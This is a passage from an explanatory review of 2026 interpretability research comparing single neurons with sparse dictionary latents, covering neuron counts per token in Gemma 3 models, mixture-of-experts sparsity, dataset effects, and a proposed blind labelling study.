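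Practical results also depend on selection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steer models about as well as trained methods. But the researchers, or a Claude agent, chose these neurons by looking at their activating texts, descriptions and outputs. The results therefore show that useful neurons exist, just as successful steering with the bridge latent showed that a useful latent exists.

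### Interpretable units, but hundreds of thousands of them

A model can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons has a clear meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

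By comparison, the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token. The contrast exaggerates the advantage of latents, because those dictionaries covered only one layer and left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, while the neuron count covers every layer. Still, even if neurons turn out to be equally interpretable, a dictionary can offer a shorter list to read.

The group also questions how widely Goodfire's sparsity figures apply. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to experts. The group hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

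In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results come from, and suggests testing nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The request is reasonable, since the same neuron in BERT seemed to have different meanings in different text collections. It applies equally to latents, because drawing them at random doesn't help if all the example texts come from one narrow source.

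The late-2026 work therefore weakens the usual argument for latents but does not reverse it. Bricken and colleagues scored latents and neurons blind, using the same rubric, so their result for that small model still holds. But finding that latents are more interpretable than neurons is less informative if researchers disagree about how interpretable neurons are.

A better comparison would take 100 random latents, 100 random neuron poles and 100 random directions from the same layer of one modern model. Several annotators would score them without knowing which was which, using texts sampled both evenly across activation strengths and by frequency. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check Cammarata's estimate of 90%. Including latents and random directions in that study would show how much of any difference comes from the units and how much from the annotators' standards.
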